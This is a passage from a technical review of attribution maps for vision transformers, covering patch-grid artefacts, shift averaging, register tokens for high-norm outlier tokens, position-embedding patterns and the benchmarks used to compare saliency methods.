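Using four positions also helped in other tasks. Depth-estimation error fell from 0.651 to 0.628, and accuracy in matching points between two photographs rose from 24.4% to 28.2% with DINOv2 and from 39.0% to 40.0% with DINOv3. In a version of the Cityscapes test with a DINOv2 model trained on computer-game scenes, overlap rose by 1.4 points overall, and a score for the pixels near object outlines, where one would expect patch borders to matter most, rose by 2.0 points.

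These results concern predictions, so they do not show that averaged attribution maps are more faithful. The procedure can still be applied to maps, and it has an advantage over random rotations because whole-pixel shifts can be undone exactly, whereas undoing a rotation requires interpolation, which blurs the map slightly.

One of Ercan's failed variants averaged the patch tokens of the shifted images before the first block and ran the transformer only once. With DINOv3, this lowered the overlap from 51.9% to 44.5%, which suggests running each shifted image through the whole model and averaging at the end.

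Four positions may be too few for an attribution map, even if they suffice for predictions. The filter (0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1) needs only two positions half a patch apart, since each pixel then gets 0.1 once and 0.7 once. But a filter with the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) looks the same after a shift of half a patch, so averaging doesn't weaken its pattern. With patches of 16 pixels, averaging over the four positions leaves any part of the grid that repeats every 8 pixels. The peak at 14 cycles per image would vanish, but one at 28 cycles could remain. Only the full set of 256 positions removes every pattern with the period of the patch, and only if the token gradients stay the same.

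### Overlapping patches and convolutional stems

Overlapping patches build a similar average into the model. Suppose patches for the same one-dimensional filter start every two pixels instead of every four. Each pixel away from the edges of the image then belongs to two patches, with a weight of 0.1 in one and 0.7 in the other, so its gradient is 0.8. The model itself responds equally to a dot at any of these positions, so the map has no grid to remove.

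Overlapping patches can still leave a grid. The filter (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), for example, would give alternating totals of 1.4 and 0.2, which form a grid with a shorter period. Overlap also needs more computation. Moving 16-pixel patches in steps of 8 pixels divides a 224-pixel image into 27×27 = 729 patches instead of 196, which makes each attention map almost 14 times as large.

A convolutional stem avoids the extra tokens by replacing the patch projection with a few convolutional layers whose small windows overlap. Four layers with 3×3 windows that move in steps of two reduce 224 pixels to 14 positions along each side of the image, as many as before. Each token is now computed from an area of 31×31 pixels, which overlaps its neighbour's by 15 pixels, so the gradient no longer has to change abruptly at a patch border. The stem can still leave artefacts of its own, because a window three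 pixels wide that moves in steps of two covers every other pixel twice.

The best available comparison of models with and without a stem comes from B-cos networks, which Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended to transformers. These networks aim to make their own weights a usable explanation. For an input x and a weight vector w of length one, a B-cos unit computes

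output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w·x)

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With B = 2 and a cosine of 0.5, the unit returns half of what a linear neuron would. It reaches its maximum only when w points in the same direction as x, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for a class.

Böhle and colleagues also remove the biases from the layers. Each layer then multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input, and the product of these factors gives one weight per pixel, as in the first step of *DAVE*. In a B-cos transformer, only the position embeddings keep the pixel scores from adding up to the class score. The experiments showed no sign that these embeddings made the explanations worse.

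*DAVE* reports results for two such transformers, one with a convolutional stem and one without:

| B-cos transformer | Grid pointing: own explanation | Grid pointing: DAVE | Energy pointing: own explanation | Energy pointing: DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without stem | 79.67 | 84.00 | 69.41 | 78.55 |
| With stem | 87.66 | 88.43 | 75.61 | 79.63 |

The model's own explanation scores 8 points higher in grid pointing with the stem than without it. Averaging adds 4.33 points without the stem and only 0.77 with it, as one would expect if the stem and the averaging partly solve the same problem. Since a B-cos explanation already treats the factors as constants, nearly all of *DAVE*'s contribution here must come from the movement and the noise. The table therefore comes closest to testing the averaging by itself.

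It is not proof, however, because the two transformers were trained separately, and the stem may have given the second one better features too. Grid pointing also detects pixel grids poorly. In their own version of the test, Böhle and colleagues smoothed most maps with a 15×15 pixel window before scoring them. That window is almost as wide as a patch, so the smoothing would have removed most of any grid.

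A stem can't help a model that is already in use, because adding one means retraining. In his talk on *DAVE*, Gairola says that most modern vision transformers have no convolutional stem and that a stem can introduce unwanted assumptions about images. He presents averaging as a way to reduce the dependence on it. The table partly supports this. Without a stem, averaging recovers about half of the difference in grid pointing and more than all of it in energy pointing.

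*Alias-Free ViT* changes more of the architecture, including the attention and the activation functions, so that the output depends less on small shifts. It reports about 99% consistency when the image shifts by fractions of a pixel and wraps around at the edges, but it requires more computation. This approach addresses the cause of the problem, because if a class score never changed under shifts, its gradient could not contain a grid fixed in place.

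### Does the average still explain the prediction?

An averaged map describes the image together with its moved copies, although the user asked only about the original image. In the one-dimensional example, the map from the original grid is correct for that image, while the averaged value of 0.4 is wrong at every pixel.

The neighbourhood is not always small, either. For standard models, *DAVE* mixes the image with noise according to

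(1 − t)·X + √(1 − (1 − t)²)·ε

with t between 0 and 0.5. At t = 0.5, the picture has half its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. If the pixel values have a variance of one, the noise then has three times the variance of the picture. The paper's own check found that the probabilities ViT-B/16 assigns change considerably more under noise than those of DeiT-III-B/16. Some of the samples behind a ViT-B/16 map may therefore be images that the model would classify differently.

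*DAVE* justifies the averaging by requiring that a map move with the image. Its researchers measured how much rotations changed the predictions on 6,000 images, and limited rotations to 20° because the probabilities changed less within that range. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, state this requirement precisely. If a model f gives the same output for every image X and its moved version τX, a faithful map of τX must be the moved map of X. They measure how well a method meets the requirement by the average similarity between the two maps, and show that averaging explanations over such movements can make them more consistent.

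Their condition is strict, and a vision transformer with a grid in its gradient does not meet it. If f(τX) = f(X) for every image X and every wrapped shift τ by whole pixels, differentiating both sides shows that the gradient at τX is the shifted gradient at X, so any pattern in the gradient moves with the image. If a grid stays in place instead, the model is not exactly invariant to shifts, even if its prediction for a given photograph never changes. The argument for averaging is therefore only approximate whenever a plain gradient has a grid to remove. The weights that *DAVE* averages are not a true gradient, so their grid could partly be an error even in a shift-invariant model.

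There is also evidence that position still influences a model's representations in later layers. Schild and de Melo placed the same content at different points of a background and followed its representation through Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The representations became more similar in the later layers of the image encoder, but clear differences remained. The experiment does not separate the effect of position relative to the patch borders from the effect of position in the whole image, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the grid.

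The best reply is that the averaged map correctly explains something else, the average class score over the shifted images. For wrapped shifts, the average of the gradients, each moved back, is exactly the gradient of that average score. In the example, 0.4 is what a dot adds on average over the four positions of the grid. Where the patch borders fall on a photograph usually depends on arbitrary cropping. There is good reason to average over the border positions when asking which part of an animal the model relies on, but not when asking why it failed on one particular image, since the position of the borders may be the cause. If the classifier itself averages its class scores over several grid positions, as Phase Marginalization does for single pixels, the averaged gradient explains the model in use and the objection no longer applies.

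A user can also map how much the attribution scores at each pixel vary between grid positions, which the average discards. Ercan measures the same variation in a model's internal features. In the example, every pixel would have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the model responded equally at all positions, the mean would be the same but the deviation would be zero. The deviation map takes little extra computation because the individual maps already exist when the average is computed. Where the deviation is large, for instance at an eye or a whisker, it is worth covering that detail at several grid positions.

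## Artefacts inside the tokens: outlier patches, register tokens and position patterns

The pixel grid stays in place when the picture moves, but the attention maps of DINOv2 and many other vision transformers have another artefact that depends on the picture. A few isolated patches, usually in plain background such as sky or a wall, are far brighter than the object. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, doesn't have these bright patches, but *DAVE* shows pronounced patch grids in the maps that several attribution methods produce for DINO, so the two artefacts have different causes.

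### Tokens ten times longer than the rest

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of the bright patches in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They measured the norm, or length, of every patch token at the output of DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model. Most tokens have norms between 0 and 100, but a small, separate group has norms roughly ten times larger. They set the cut-off by hand at 150, which marks 2.37% of the tokens as outliers, or about six in an image of 256 patches.

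The outliers separate from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40, and only after about a third of training. Darcet and colleagues found them in the three largest of six DINOv2 models. They tend to appear on patches that closely resemble their four neighbours. They are also more common near the border of the image than in the centre, probably because people usually photograph objects in the middle. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens are outliers.

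To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. One predicted where in the image the token's patch lies, another reconstructed the patch's pixels, and others classified the whole image.

| Task | Normal patch token | Outlier token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Type of aircraft, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
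| Model of car, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

Outlier tokens hold less information about their own patch and more about the whole image than normal tokens do. The difference in whole-image information is very large for aircraft and cars but only 3.2 points for ImageNet. These results show what information a linear model can extract from a token, but not whether the network uses it.

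### Reused patches, and registers to replace them

Darcet and colleagues propose that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. A patch of blue sky surrounded by more blue sky adds little information, so little is lost when the model overwrites its token. Masked autoencoders, which learn only to reconstruct hidden patches, show no such artefacts. Darcet and colleagues suspect this is because this training never requires a summary of the whole image.

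If the model needs storage space, the obvious remedy is to provide some. Register tokens are extra learned vectors that join the sequence at the input, like the class token, and that the model discards at the output. One register is enough to remove the visible artefacts. Darcet and colleagues used four, which add less than 2% to the computation, and trained three kinds of model with and without them:

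| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k overlap | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-B | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2-L | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

All figures are percentages. Object discovery uses LOST, an algorithm that finds objects by comparing patch features, without using labels. Its score is the share of images in which it finds a labelled object. Registers greatly improve object discovery for two of the models, while classification scores hardly change.

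DINOv2 with registers still has high-norm tokens, but they are now the registers. In a version with one register, the type of aircraft can be predicted from the register with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for the outliers in the version without it. Ordinary patch tokens hold about as much local information as before. Registers thus keep the model from overwriting a few patches.

*ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four registers by default. The paper attributes its cleaner attention maps to the registers and relative position embeddings together, so the maps do not show how much the registers contribute.

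### What the reassessment confirmed

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on more models. It confirmed the original findings for DINOv2-g, but several of them did not hold for other models.

A model's size alone does not determine whether it has outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in DeiT-III-S and OpenCLIP-B, but not in DINOv2-S or DINOv2-B. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. Darcet and colleagues had already reported outliers in the Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, and their size threshold applied to DINOv2, so the newer results are only a limited correction to their work.

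The reassessment also tested what the tokens contain. Each cell below gives the result for normal tokens first and outliers second.

| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT-III-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
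| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

The pixel and class results support the original account for the three standard transformers with real outliers, but the position results support it clearly only for DINOv2-g. In OpenCLIP-B, position predictions from outliers are correct more often than those from normal patches, although the wrong ones are further from the true position.

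Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the longest 2% of tokens in each model as outliers, including in DINOv2-S, which has no separate group of long tokens. Its longest 2% still do worse on the position and pixel tests, so some of the loss of local information may come with greater length in general.

Swin and PVT, which reduce the resolution from stage to stage, behave differently. In PVT-b2, the longest tokens predict their own position perfectly but predict the class less well. The final grid has only 49 cells, so the longest 2% of tokens amounts to about one per image. Predicting that token's position would be trivial if it were always in the same cell.

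The reassessment could test registers only on DINOv2, the one model with public versions both with and without them. Registers cleaned the attention maps of DINOv2-g, and ImageNet accuracy was 0.4 to 0.7 points higher with registers at all four model sizes. The Small and Base models had no outliers to remove, so their gains must have another source, perhaps just the separate training runs.

For attribution, the most important disagreement is whether bright patches in an attention map are always high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright patches in DINOv2-L without matching norms at the output, and concluded that bright patches and high-norm tokens are different things. But the last block's attention is computed from the tokens that enter the block, not those that leave it. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) observed that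 the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in the last layer, so they looked for outliers one layer earlier. Some of the bright patches may therefore have had high norms when the class token attended to them. *SinkPruner* (2026), which presents a method for removing redundant image tokens from vision-language models, also reports that in its examples, spikes in the class token's attention coincide with unusually high-norm tokens, mostly in repetitive regions.

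*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) splits tokens into simpler features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a vector from a small number of learned components. It links outlier features mainly to texture and background, and register features to objects. Zeroing the five most active features reduced the similarity of the patch representations to the originals by 48.17% for registers but only 0.31% for outliers. However, the study analysed layer 8 of DINOv2-S and again treated a top percentage of tokens by length as outliers. If that model has no real outliers, the 0.31% is weak evidence about those in DINOv2-g. The register figure is also hard to interpret, because zeroing the five least active features had nearly the same effect, 47.05%.

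### Moving the outliers without retraining

Retraining a large model just to add registers takes a lot of compute. Jiang and colleagues found that the outliers appear after a single feed-forward layer, in block 6 of OpenCLIP-B/16 and block 17 of DINOv2-L, counting from zero. They also found that fewer than 10 neurons in the first model and fewer than 25 in the second are consistently very active at the outlier positions, and called these register neurons.

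Their method appends one extra token, initially all zeros, to the sequence. For each register neuron, it finds the highest activation among all tokens, copies this value to the extra token and sets the neuron to zero in all other tokens. The outlier then forms in the extra token, which serves as a test-time register. The patch tokens keep normal lengths. Copying equally high activations into random neurons did not move the outliers.

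Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, which measures how well OpenCLIP matches images to class names without further training, stayed at 71.3% for the B/16 model and 76.4% for the L/14 model. On DINOv2-L, the method comes close to trained registers:

| DINOv2-L | ADE20k overlap | Object discovery | Overlap of the attention map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2 | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Trained registers | 49.1 | 56.2 | 33.9 |
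| Test-time register | 49.1 | 53.8 | 38.9 |

The last column gives the segmentation overlap of the last layer's attention map. The model with trained registers has cleaner-looking maps and labels more pixels correctly overall (91.4% against 87.6%), but its overlap is lower than the original model's. In OpenCLIP, however, the test-time register raised the overlap from 34.7% to 40.0%. Removing the bright patches therefore doesn't guarantee a better localisation score.

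Another experiment tests the idea that outliers store information about the image. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the register neurons in OpenCLIP-B/16, zero-shot accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%, so the model depends on its outliers. They then gave each attention head one fixed key vector and one fixed value vector, both averaged over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. These vectors are the same for every image, so they can't store anything about the current one. At least for this task, the model seems to need somewhere to direct its attention, not the information that linear models can read from the outliers. Jiang and colleagues similarly conclude that registers work mainly as a constant bias on attention.

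The method has to be configured for each model, with 10 register neurons and a norm threshold of 75 for OpenCLIP-B/16, and 45 neurons and a threshold of 150 for DINOv2-L. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, use more training than this method but less than full retraining. They keep the original model frozen as a teacher and train a copy with registers to imitate it, without labels. They report fewer artefact tokens and better segmentation and depth prediction. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) treats tokens that attract a large share of attention as part of a structured computation, and proposes using them to guide image generation.

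### Patterns tied to position

*Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an artefact that registers do not remove. Colouring the patch tokens by their main directions of variation reveals patterns that stay in nearly the same place in the frame when the picture changes. Unlike the pixel grid, these patterns differ from patch to patch. They also occur in small models without unusually long tokens. This is compatible with the clean norm maps that Baxevanakis and colleagues found for DINOv2-B, because a norm map shows only a token's length, not its direction.

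Yang and colleagues trace the patterns to the position embeddings. DINOv2 produces similar patterns when given an input of zeros, which leaves only the position embeddings, and a DINOv2 trained without position embeddings produces none. Neither test is conclusive, since an input of zeros is unlike any photograph and a model trained without position embeddings may differ in other ways. Yang and colleagues say the underlying reason remains unclear.

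Their method separates each output into three parts:

output ≈ content + position + remainder

It takes 768 random crops of one image, flips some of them, and runs the model on each. An ear then appears at many different positions in the frame. Whatever stays with the ear belongs to the content, and whatever stays with the position in the frame belongs to the artefact. Suppose one component of the output has these invented values:

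| | At position 1 | At position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | 5 | 7 |
| Wall | 1 | 3 |

Position 2 adds 2 whatever the patch shows, and the ear's value is 4 higher than the wall's at either position. If the wall's value at position 2 were 4, the extra 1 would mostly go into the remainder, which represents interactions between content and position. The method learns the content as a small network that maps image coordinates to features, and the position part as a map shared by all crops. A penalty keeps the remainder small.

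This takes about 100 to 160 seconds per image. Yang and colleagues therefore train a single transformer block on 10,000 cleaned images to predict the content part directly from the model's output. They call the full method DVT and report these results, in percent:

| Model | ADE20k overlap | Depth accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 31.03 → 32.40 | 73.19 → 73.53 |
| DeiT-III | 32.73 → 36.57 | 72.16 → 71.36 |
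| CLIP | 40.51 → 41.10 | 73.95 → 74.61 |
| DINOv2 | 47.29 → 48.66 | 86.88 → 87.58 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 48.22 → 49.34 | 87.88 → 88.26 |

Depth accuracy is the share of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Segmentation improves for every model. DINOv2 improves almost as much with registers (1.12 points) as without them (1.37), which supports treating outliers and position patterns as separate problems.

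In a simpler segmentation test, nearly half of the improvement came from combining many views of the same object rather than from removing position. The original features scored 65.35%. Combining the crops without a separate position part raised the score to 67.81%, and adding the position part raised it to 70.82%.

DVT cleans only the patch tokens output by the last block. A standard ViT-B/16 doesn't use these tokens for its class scores, so adding DVT doesn't change the prediction or its gradient and LRP maps. DVT can help attribution only where the classifier or the explanation uses the final patch tokens, as in segmentation.

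A position pattern reaches an ordinary attribution map earlier, through the queries, keys and values that the model computes from the affected tokens. Rollout includes the pattern to the extent that it changes the attention weights. Gradient methods and LRP also include its effect on the class, and PA-LRP can show the input position embedding's share separately. The small shifts in *DAVE* can blur a pattern that alternates from patch to patch, but they can't remove one that changes slowly across the whole image. Yang and colleagues describe the patterns in the shallower layers as changing slowly in this way.

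### How outliers enter each kind of map

Rollout has no way to tell an outlier from an important patch. Take an invented ViT-B/16 in which one patch token becomes an outlier halfway through. In the upper six layers, every token gives it 40% of its attention and spreads the rest evenly over the other 196 tokens. The brightness of the patch on the rollout map then depends on the lower six layers:

| Map | Outlier's patch | Any other patch | Ratio |
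|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.400 | 0.0031 | 131 |
| Rollout, lower-layer tokens attend only to themselves | 0.394 | 0.0030 | 131 |
| Rollout, lower-layer tokens attend evenly to all | 0.011 | 0.0050 | 2.2 |

If the lower layers mix the tokens, rollout traces most of the outlier's score back to other patches. Real models probably lie between the two cases. Where lower heads attend to nearby patches, the bright spot spreads to its neighbours. Even a ratio of 2.2 can dominate the picture after the usual rescaling. Gildenblat's filter, which keeps only the strongest attention weights, worsens the problem.

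Gradient-weighted methods and LRP also account for what the outlier passes on. Suppose the class token gives 0.5 of its attention to an outlier, 0.3 to an object patch and 0.2 to a background patch. The outlier's value vector is zero. With an attention weight of 1, the object patch would change the class score by +2 and the background patch would change it by −1. The total change is then 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. Raw attention ranks the outlier first, whereas GenAtt, LeGrad and CP-LRP all give it zero.

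But the outlier halves the output, even though it contributes nothing to the total. If the class token could not attend to it, the softmax would raise the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the total would double to 0.8. AttnLRP can capture some of this effect, because its softmax rule gives the outlier's matching score a negative relevance whenever that score is positive.

OpenCLIP may be close to this case. Darcet and colleagues saw the outliers clearly in its queries and keys but not in its values. That would explain why registers did not help OpenCLIP with object discovery, which was tested using the values. Yet switching off the register neurons in OpenCLIP-B/16 lowered its accuracy by 15.7 points. The fixed replacement that restored the accuracy included both a key and a value vector, so the experiment doesn't show whether the key alone would have been enough.

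In other models, outliers may pass on information that does affect the class. A high relevance on the outlier token is then correct, but SkipPLUS and LeGrad leave it at that position and don't trace it any further. In OpenCLIP-B/16, the outliers would be present in five of the six sets of tokens that SkipPLUS scores. GradSkip's weighting by vector length favours outliers directly.

An LRP pass that continues to the pixels can return an outlier token's relevance to the patches its information came from. If a token over the sky contains information about a bird, most of its relevance should end up on the bird. How well this works depends on the rules for every layer in between and on how much relevance goes to biases. Comparing LRP maps of the same model with and without a test-time register would be a direct check. The register barely changes the predictions, so a large change in the map would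 point to a problem in the propagation.

Register tokens, whether trained or not, do not correspond to image patches, so the map does not show relevance that stays on them. Rollout similarly omits the share that traces back to the class token's starting vector. A clean map from a model with registers can therefore leave out a substantial part of the explanation, and the total relevance on the registers is worth reporting next to it.

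### Does the score say anything about the patch beneath?

In the upper layers, relevance on an outlier token provides very little information about the image region at its position. Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers outside the image, and zero-shot accuracy did not fall. If the region under an outlier, such as a patch of sky, had been evidence for the class, moving the outlier should have lowered accuracy.

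They also moved outliers onto regions that did matter. CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone has written the name of another object on it, and in their test this attack succeeded 50.5% of the time. With outliers placed on the text, the success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text (7.6%). An outlier thus seems to remove the content of its patch from the rest of the computation, so a high score on such a token is unlikely to reflect what the patch shows.

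The region still has some relevance, though. The outlier probably formed there because the patch was plain, and before it formed, other tokens could take up the patch's content. A patch of water under an outlier may therefore still have helped the model recognise a boat, through its neighbours or the lower layers. The outlier's score isn't evidence either way.

Painting over the patch and measuring the drop in the class score tests the image region rather than the token. In plain surroundings, a patch of uniform colour is as redundant as the original, so the outlier may form in the same place again. The score may then hardly change, even if the model depends on having an outlier somewhere. Testing the token requires intervening inside the network, as Jiang and colleagues did. When a map shows an isolated bright patch on plain background, a user can check the token norms in the upper layers,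 preferably before the last one. If the token is an outlier, it is more honest to mark the patch as unknown than to colour it as evidence.

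## How the maps are tested, and why the rankings disagree

Most of the scores quoted so far come from papers that introduced one of the competing methods. Each team chose which models, images and settings to use, and its own method usually ranked first. Two studies from 2026 compare only existing methods, and in both the ranking changes with the model and the test.

### Thirteen methods on the same images

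Nishankar and colleagues applied 13 methods to eight classifiers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The classifiers were ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six newer designs, including Swin-B, PVT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT, which replaces the softmax in its attention with a linear formula that takes less computation. They report rollout and AttnLRP results only for ViT-B/16. The newer designs have no class token for rollout to start from, and the AttnLRP software has no rules for their types of attention.

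The table shows some of the results for ViT-B/16. Sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image is slightly disturbed, so a lower value means a more stable map.

| Method | Pointing game (chance: 0.59) | Energy inside the exact outline (chance: 0.18) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |
| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.19 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
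| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 |

RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high.

Rollout has by far the most stable maps, but they are nearly flat, and their highest point falls inside the object's bounding box only slightly more often than a random point would. Stability alone is weak evidence that a method is good, because a method that produced the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

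Grad-CAM++ ranks last of 13 methods in the pointing game but second of the six methods with an energy score. The pointing game uses only the map's highest pixel, so a stray peak in the background counts as a miss even if much of the map lies on the object.

The sensitivity scores depend heavily on the software. When Nishankar's team reran Grad-CAM on 100 images with a slightly different implementation, its sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94, which would move Grad-CAM from well behind AttnLRP to well ahead of it.

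Rankings also carry over poorly between models. The rank correlation between two models' pointing-game results averaged 0.35, and it was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on that EfficientViT, which is below chance. A ranking measured on ViT-B/16 is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would rank on other transformers.

The benchmark has three relevant weaknesses. It reports the energy score only for gradient and Grad-CAM methods, so rollout and AttnLRP have no result on the more informative localisation measure. It also takes the absolute value of every map before scoring it, which makes a region that counts against the class look like evidence for it. This affects AttnLRP but not rollout, whose scores are never negative. Finally, some scores may rest on fewer than 1,000 images. All 33 pointing-game scores for PVT-v2,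 MobileViT-v2 and the smaller EfficientViT are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each came from 50 images.

### Does it help to read the model's own routing?

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tests a possible reason why methods suit some models better than others. It hypothesizes that the more directly a method uses the operations that produce the model's decision, the more faithful its map is. If so, rollout should have an advantage over Grad-CAM, which works from gradients.

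The main experiment uses maps of silicon wafers with 64×64 pixels, in which each pixel marks a working chip, a failed chip or the empty background. The researchers trained four models to distinguish eight patterns of failure and a ninth class for wafers without any, then paired ViT-Tiny with rollout and the other three models with Grad-CAM. They set the highest-scoring pixels to zero step by step and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability, so lower is better. These are the results for one training run of each model:

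| Model and its method | Own method, zeros | Random order, zeros | RISE, zeros | Own method, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

With zeros as the fill, rollout on ViT-Tiny was far better than a random order, while Grad-CAM was close to random on both convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four classifiers, so a good classifier does not necessarily give a good map. The most useful comparison is between the two methods on ViT-Tiny. Grad-CAM scored 0.492 there, about the same as a random order, so rollout's advantage is not due only to the model or its small patches.

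However, another comparison on the same model counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis. If directness were decisive, the last layer's attention should do at least as well as rollout, because it is part of the model's computation, whereas rollout multiplies averaged matrices that the model never multiplies. The last layer's attention did worse, scoring 0.367 against 0.211 for rollout over three training runs. The paper explains this by adding another factor, the number of layers a method covers. That is plausible, but each added factor makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

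RISE uses only the model's inputs and outputs, yet it beats every other method in the table. This may be partly because RISE builds its maps by setting regions to zero and recording the model's response, which is very close to what the test does.

Replacing the removed pixels with a blurred version of the image moves ResNet18 to first place and drops ViT-Tiny from first to third, just ahead of Swin-Tiny. The paper suggests that a blurred cluster of failed chips still looks like a cluster, so the model can still recognise it. Blurring pixels in random order would show whether rollout still beats chance.

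A second dataset, MVTec AD, contains photographs of industrial products. The models had been pretrained on ImageNet and only had to distinguish defective products from good ones. In the perturbation test, the ranking reversed even with zeros as the fill. Grad-CAM on ResNet18 scored 0.413, while rollout on ViT-Tiny came last with 0.770. The same rollout maps came first in the localisation test, where their overlap with the labelled defects was 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps.

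The fill can also fail badly on the second dataset. In one test on 50 images, the area under the curve was 0.989 for ViT-Tiny with a finer version of RISE. The curve runs until every pixel is zero, so the model must have kept predicting a defect with near certainty after most of the product was gone. Perhaps a product with large blank areas looks defective to the model. If so, the test measures the model's reaction to the blank areas rather than the importance of what they replaced.

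### What a perturbation test really removes

The zeros, grey, blur or noise that replace a patch are also image content. Painting part of a black cat black changes nothing, so the test records no effect even if that part was decisive. On a white wall, the same paint adds a dark square with sharp edges, and the class score may fall because the image no longer resembles anything in the training data. On the wafers, zero at least stands for the background, but a hole in the middle of a wafer is still unlike the wafers the model was trained on.

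The order of removal also affects how well a map does. A model might recognise a cat as long as it sees at least one ear. Suppose one map ranks both ears at the top, and another ranks the left ear first and the right ear last. If the test removes the highest-scoring regions first, the model's cat score drops early for the first map but stays high until the end for the second, which is the worst possible result. If it removes the lowest-scoring regions first, the second map does as well as any map can, because the left ear remains until the last step. The second map finds a sufficient region but misses a substitute. Whether that is a defect depends on how much a map should cover, which is unsettled.

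Differences in resolution make these comparisons less fair. Five per cent of a 224×224 image is about 2,500 pixels. With a patch-level map, removing that many pixels deletes roughly ten whole patches and leaves the other 186 intact. With a pixel-level map, the removed pixels may be scattered over the image, and if they were spread evenly, every patch would lose about 13. Damage to every token could lower the class score quickly, which helps the pixel-level map when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first and hurts it when the lowest-scoring are removed first. Neither effect depends much on which map identified the right evidence. Adding up the pixel scores within each patch and then removing whole patches would test both maps at the same resolution, although it ignores any detail finer than a patch.

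Vision transformers can process any number of tokens, so Mehri leaves the masked patches out of the input instead of filling them in. The remaining patches keep their original position embeddings, so each still carries its location even if most of its neighbours are missing. This avoids choosing a fill colour and creates no artificial edges. It also works for the black cat, since a missing token is different from a black one.

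Dropping tokens can still distort the test. An ordinary model is trained on images with all 196 patches, so an image with only 50 may be as far from its training data as a blackened one. The softmax also redistributes the missing tokens' attention among those that remain, whereas a painted patch can still receive attention. If a map follows the outline of a bird exactly, the positions of the remaining tokens preserve the bird's shape as a gap. The method also needs a model that accepts an incomplete grid, so models that divide the grid into windows or merge neighbouring tokens would have to be changed first.

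*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) argues that changes to the input can be poor proxies for a patch's importance, because evidence for a class forms through interactions between patch tokens across layers. This problem would remain even if pixels could be deleted perfectly. Activation patching replaces the model's internal states instead of pixels, so it can test what a token contributes at a particular layer. That is different from what the image region beneath the token contributed, and for an outlier token the two may have little in common.

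### Order, size and noise

A perturbation curve depends only on the order of the scores. A map that scores three patches 100, 2 and 1 gets the same curve as one that scores them 3, 2 and 1, although the first suggests that a single patch almost entirely determined the prediction. Correlation tests are stricter because they also use the sizes of the scores. They remove random groups of pixels and check whether the output drops more when the removed group has a higher total score.

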